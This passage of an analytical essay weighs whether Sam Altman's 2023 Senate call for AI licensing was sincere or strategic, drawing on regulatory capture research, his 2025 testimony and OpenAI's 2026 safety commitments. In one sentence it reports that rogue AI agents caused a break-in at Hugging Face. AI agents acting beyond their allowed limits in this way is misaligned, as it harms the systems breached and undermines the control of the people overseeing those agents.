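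OpenAI would also have been taking a risk, since other groups can capture an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that capture need not involve corruption, and lists industries whose interests AI threatens, including education, healthcare, law and the media. Any of them might press a central AI regulator to hold AI back. Stigler similarly wrote that politics lets powerful outsiders into an industry's affairs and gives small firms more influence than they would have in an open market. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received the largest quotas relative to their size.

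Altman's request that the burden fall on OpenAI, Google and the other leading companies is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that he wanted to overwhelm small companies with paperwork. But whoever helps set the threshold for regulation can influence which companies fall above or below it and what rules apply to them. Altman offered to send Kennedy a long list of further tests. When Kennedy asked if anyone was qualified to run the system, Altman offered to recommend people. He also told Hawley that OpenAI wanted to "build on" the standards it had developed for releasing GPT-4.

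Congress would have needed OpenAI's help, and that dependence is a problem even though there is nothing sinister about offering expertise to a senator who asks for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three features that make an industry prone to capture, all of which AI has: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. This seems a more realistic gain for OpenAI than a licence fee that drives start-ups out of business.

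In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and policy organisations, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted a policy as captured only if it harmed the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By that standard, a licensing requirement that Congress never enacted is at most an attempt at capture.

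Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about its influence. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. An economist said the worry about companies using rules to keep out newcomers "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A think-tank executive thought AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses.

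The economist's point agrees with the arithmetic above, but the executive's is out of date. According to R Street, five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. That competition gives companies more reason to want protection than they had when Altman testified. The researchers also interviewed a small sample, chosen partly by convenience, so the interviews are better evidence of what informed people feared than of what companies were doing.

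The experts saw more danger in companies' power to set the agenda, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies can do this by deciding which risks policymakers discuss, or by promoting their own safety practices as the model for regulation. Altman did some of both in his testimony. This kind of influence doesn't require a licence or any intention to mislead.

Later research has also concentrated on resistance to regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and argues that a powerful industry facing regulation gains by denying risks and delaying action. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances. The most common included disputed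 readings or outright violations of existing law, and claims that regulation stifles innovation. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and the Senate hearing was not one of the four events.

Altman acknowledged the risk, but a company can call for regulation in general and still fight particular rules. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private. One of their interviewees said that during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, companies tried to raise the amount of computing power that would make a model count as advanced, so that the strictest rules would cover fewer models.

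## What Altman and OpenAI did afterwards

Nobody can directly observe whether Altman meant his warning, but his later actions can offer some evidence. A sincere speaker would probably keep supporting safety rules even when they got in the way, and would give something up to reduce the danger, whereas a merely strategic one would probably support rules only while they were popular or far off.

Much of what a chief executive does is consistent with both sincerity and strategy. If a sincere executive would ask a worried Senate for regulation nine times out of ten, and a strategic one eight times out of ten, the request is very weak evidence of sincerity. If a sincere executive would give up a year's profit for safety three times out of ten, and a strategic one only once in twenty, the sincere executive is six times as likely to do it. Giving up the profit is therefore a costly signal, an act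 that supports a stated belief because someone without that belief would be unlikely to make the sacrifice. These figures are invented, but they also show that the absence of a sacrifice is much weaker evidence of strategy, since most sincere executives in the example would not make one either.

Altman could have sincerely wanted a licence in 2023 and come to believe by 2025 that it was a mistake. He could also have feared AI all along while caring little about the licence proposal, so abandoning it is not necessarily evidence that he never feared AI.

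### Marcus's two judgments

Near the end of the 2023 hearing, Altman told Blumenthal, "You know how much I care," and Blumenthal agreed that he cared "deeply and intensely". Marcus then vouched for Altman's sincerity, although he had opened his own testimony by warning against relying on trust. He had described the big technology companies' preferred plan as "Trust us", asked why anyone should, and added, "Missions drift", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

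Marcus had turned against Altman by August 2024, when he published *OpenAI's Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people* in the Guardian, under a headline that ended "We should be very afraid." In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, written on the second anniversary of the hearing, Marcus (2025) asked whether Altman had meant any of what he said. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have," he wrote. He now thought Altman was "phenomenal at reading the room" and told people what they wanted to hear.

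One of Marcus's reasons concerns money. When Kennedy asked Altman if he made a lot of money, Altman answered under oath, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy said, "Really?" and Altman said yes. Marcus objects that Altman had an indirect stake in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary through his holdings in Y Combinator. He adds that Altman did not mention owning the OpenAI Startup Fund, which Altman later gave up under pressure.

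Altman's answer may be true if equity means shares in his own name, and Marcus does not say how much the indirect stake was worth. But Kennedy was asking about money, and a candid witness would have mentioned both holdings, especially when the senator sounded surprised. The omission is slight evidence that Altman's warning was strategic. It also weakens what would otherwise be good evidence of his sincerity, since a founder who takes no share in a company worth billions has given up a fortune. It is very little evidence of whether Altman feared AI, because people can own shares in a technology that frightens them.

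Marcus also writes that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation, and that Altman once threatened to leave the EU. If Marcus is right about the timing, this is more awkward for Altman than anything he said in 2025, because a later change of mind cannot explain it. Altman could still have wanted licences for the most powerful models and honestly thought a particular European draft was bad.

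Marcus's complaint about copyright is easier to check. In 2023 Altman told Blackburn that creators should get significant benefit from AI "no matter what the law is". Marcus says OpenAI has since pushed for free training material and an exemption from copyright law. Altman's 2025 testimony to senators partly supports this. He said "things can fall apart" if American rules on training data were not competitive with those elsewhere. His commitment seems to have weakened as it became expensive, as one would expect of a strategic speaker, but it was a commitment to artists and did not concern catastrophic risk.

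### GPT-5 and advertising

Altman's assurance at the hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months is less revealing, because it doesn't indicate whether he was being sincere or strategic. In May 2025 he was still naming o3 as an example of the company's latest models, so OpenAI had not contradicted him by releasing GPT-5 quickly. But that doesn't show when training began, and a company that was not ready to train its next model would have lost nothing by saying so.

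Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements to earn a return for its investors. Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never," but said he really liked having subscriptions. OpenAI could therefore run ads later without breaking a promise.

Altman told Hawley and Ossoff that OpenAI was not trying to increase use of its products and would even prefer less use, because it was short of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Two years later he told another committee that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. He was proud of its lead over other AI services and said the company needed to "keep pushing on that". His earlier remark is best understood as a description of a chip shortage. It made OpenAI sound less like a social media company to senators who disliked social media, but it has no bearing on his fears about AI.

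### The 2025 testimony

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, wanted AI regulated as lightly as Congress had regulated the early internet, and President Trump had already reversed much of the previous administration's AI policy. OpenAI also needed more from the government than it had in 2023. It was building a site in Abilene, Texas, that Altman said would be the world's largest AI training facility, and he asked for fast permits and abundant energy. In his spoken opening statement, he recalled learning to program in an attic in St. Louis and praised American innovation, but did not repeat his warning that AI could "go quite wrong".

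Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, records the exchange that critics remember. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong's introduction describes this as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release. That overstates Altman's answer, because Cruz had asked about government approval and had described it as heavy-handed. At the same hearing, Altman told another senator that outside testing was an important part of OpenAI's process.

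Still, a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman had asked for one in 2023. This time he said he was nervous about "standards being set too early" and that the industry should work them out first, and a government body could then adopt them. He did not tell Cruz that he still wanted a narrow approval process for the most capable models, though he could have done so while opposing a heavy-handed one.

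Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman said no. "I think some policy is good," he said, but as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. This is the best evidence that he changed his mind, since he described the change himself. He did not say what he had learned. He gave his most concrete example to another senator, saying that OpenAI's announcements of new features so often excluded the EU that this had become something of an in-joke. Late access is a real drawback of regulation, but Altman already knew in 2023 that rules could slow American companies. He gave no reason to think that the danger had become smaller.

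Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, asked about a patchwork of state laws. Altman said it would be "quite bad" and that he could not imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. He preferred "one federal framework that is light touch", which would probably require preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Wanting a single federal rule is not suspicious in itself, since Marcus, who wanted much stricter regulation, had also told the 2023 hearing that separate rules for Missouri and California would be a costly way to govern AI. Altman's preference for a light rule matters much more than his preference for a single one.

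He also told Cruz that staying ahead of China required "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". An agency with the power to refuse licences could not meet that condition, because a refusal slows a company down. In 2023 Altman had supported Marcus's call for an international body, admitting that it sounded naive but citing the agency that inspects nuclear programmes as a precedent. In 2025 he talked mostly about getting the whole world to use American chips and AI services.

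Altman was therefore not firmly committed to the licence proposal. It is harder to say whether he changed his mind or had only supported it while it was useful. The timing makes the second explanation more likely, because his views moved in the same direction as the government's and as his company's need for government support. His reply to Schatz means a real change of mind is still possible, though the reply would be more convincing if he had explained what changed.

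### Back to regulation

In April 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team published more ambitious policy ideas in a paper on the economic effects of superintelligence, including public wealth funds and shorter working weeks. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics initially saw the ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism". On the same day, The New Yorker published an investigation, a year and a half in the making, that questioned, among other things, Altman's trustworthiness on AI safety. OpenAI's paper was mostly about how to share the gains from AI, and it is not evidence about his Senate warning.

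In June, OpenAI made a proposal that was closer to what Altman had asked for in 2023. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework based on state laws for frontier models. It also called for strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, as the main federal institution for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* identifies the state laws as those of California and New York, along with a bill in Illinois. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the three states for moving the country toward a common baseline.

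The plan goes further than the voluntary standards Altman preferred in 2025 but stops short of requiring a licence. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger Zvi, includes an assessment that it was unclear what should happen if tests suggested that a model was too dangerous to deploy. OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws that address the same frontier risks. A company gives up little by supporting rules that states have already passed, and it gains a great deal if a federal law then prevents other states from passing stricter ones. The plan could easily have come from a company acting strategically or from a sincere one that had lost its enthusiasm for licences.

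Altman disagreed with the White House only mildly. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an executive order that week put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier AI, but OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do it. Altman endorsed the order on social media anyway.

In July he described something close to the prior approval that he had opposed in 2025. Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* that OpenAI had changed its plans in talks with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models to the public. Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" but did not say what the changes were. He may have found government review less disastrous than he had expected. But he also had good reason to be polite about officials whose agreement he needed for the next release, so his praise is poor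 evidence of what he believed.

On 29 July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Altman said during a visit to Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development. In 2025 he had told Lummis that this was no time to slow down. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) attributed the company's change of course to the rogue agents. An incident like that is a good reason for an honest person to reconsider, and it is a better explanation than any Altman gave for his shift in 2025. His change of mind is plausible, but OpenAI had just caused an embarrassing break-in and also had good reason to sound responsible in front of lawmakers, so his statement alone doesn't rule out damage control.

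### Pacing the frontier

The best test so far of Altman's willingness to make a sacrifice began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists the three steps Amodei proposed: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the governments of those countries would seek cooperation from authoritarian ones where possible.

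Altman and Elon Musk backed the call the same day, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Making this promise is easy, but a company that keeps it exposes its secrets and mistakes to people it does not control, so keeping it would be fairly strong evidence that the company is serious.

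Amodei also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. On 14 September Altman wrote that he would welcome a federal framework but that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to start. He said pacing did not mean stopping. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026), he explained that companies' older safety policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given step.

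This mostly agrees with his answer to Hawley in 2023. Although he rejected a six-month pause then, he asked instead for standards that a model must meet before training, and a safety case before a large training run is very close to that. It also covers the stage of development that his proposal to Kennedy missed. Altman has been more consistent on this point than his critics allow, which is evidence of sincerity.

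In 2023 Altman wanted independent experts to judge whether a model met safety standards, but OpenAI writes its own safety cases. These will restrain the company only if someone can reject a bad one and delay the training run.

The most expensive act on record is OpenAI's delay in selling shares to the public. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing toward possibly record-breaking public offerings, but added that OpenAI had said it would hold off that year while it continued its safety work. Giving up a year's access to public investors could cost a company a great deal, and an executive who talked about safety only for strategic reasons would be reluctant to do it. However, companies also postpone offerings because the market is poor or their accounts are not ready, and the safety explanation came from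 OpenAI itself. The delay is moderate evidence of Altman's sincerity, and would be stronger evidence if investors had been pressing to buy.

Altman's September position is also some evidence against Marcus's theory that he just adjusts his views to his audience. In 2025 he had moved toward the administration's view, but in 2026 he supported slower development even though Trump opposed it and OpenAI depended on the administration's goodwill. He was not alone, however, since many lawmakers were alarmed by then and OpenAI's main rival had already spoken out.

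### Sacks and Aronoff

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thought the companies were asking for permission they did not need. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) gives his challenge in its headline: "You Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down". The challenge is a natural test of the companies' sincerity, and Altman accepted part of it when he said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress.

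A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one and leave the world no safer. A sincere executive could therefore refuse to slow down unless competitors did too. OpenAI's failure to give up its position for safety is only weak evidence that Altman did not mean what he said, though giving it up would be strong evidence that he did.

In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside testing and give the government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture". Sacks consistently prefers voluntary restraint to law, but together his two responses leave a worried executive with nothing to ask of the government that he would accept. The accusation was aimed at Amodei's plan and does not help to decide whether Altman was sincere.

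Kate Aronoff, a writer at The New Republic, objects to the whole inquiry, arguing in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026) that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. She was writing in October, during what she called a "media blitz" by Altman. She is right about legislation, because a law binds a company whether or not its chief executive means well, and senators in 2023 did not need to know what Altman felt to write one. Her argument is weaker for outside evaluators and safety cases, because OpenAI has promised these voluntarily and no federal law requires it to keep its word.
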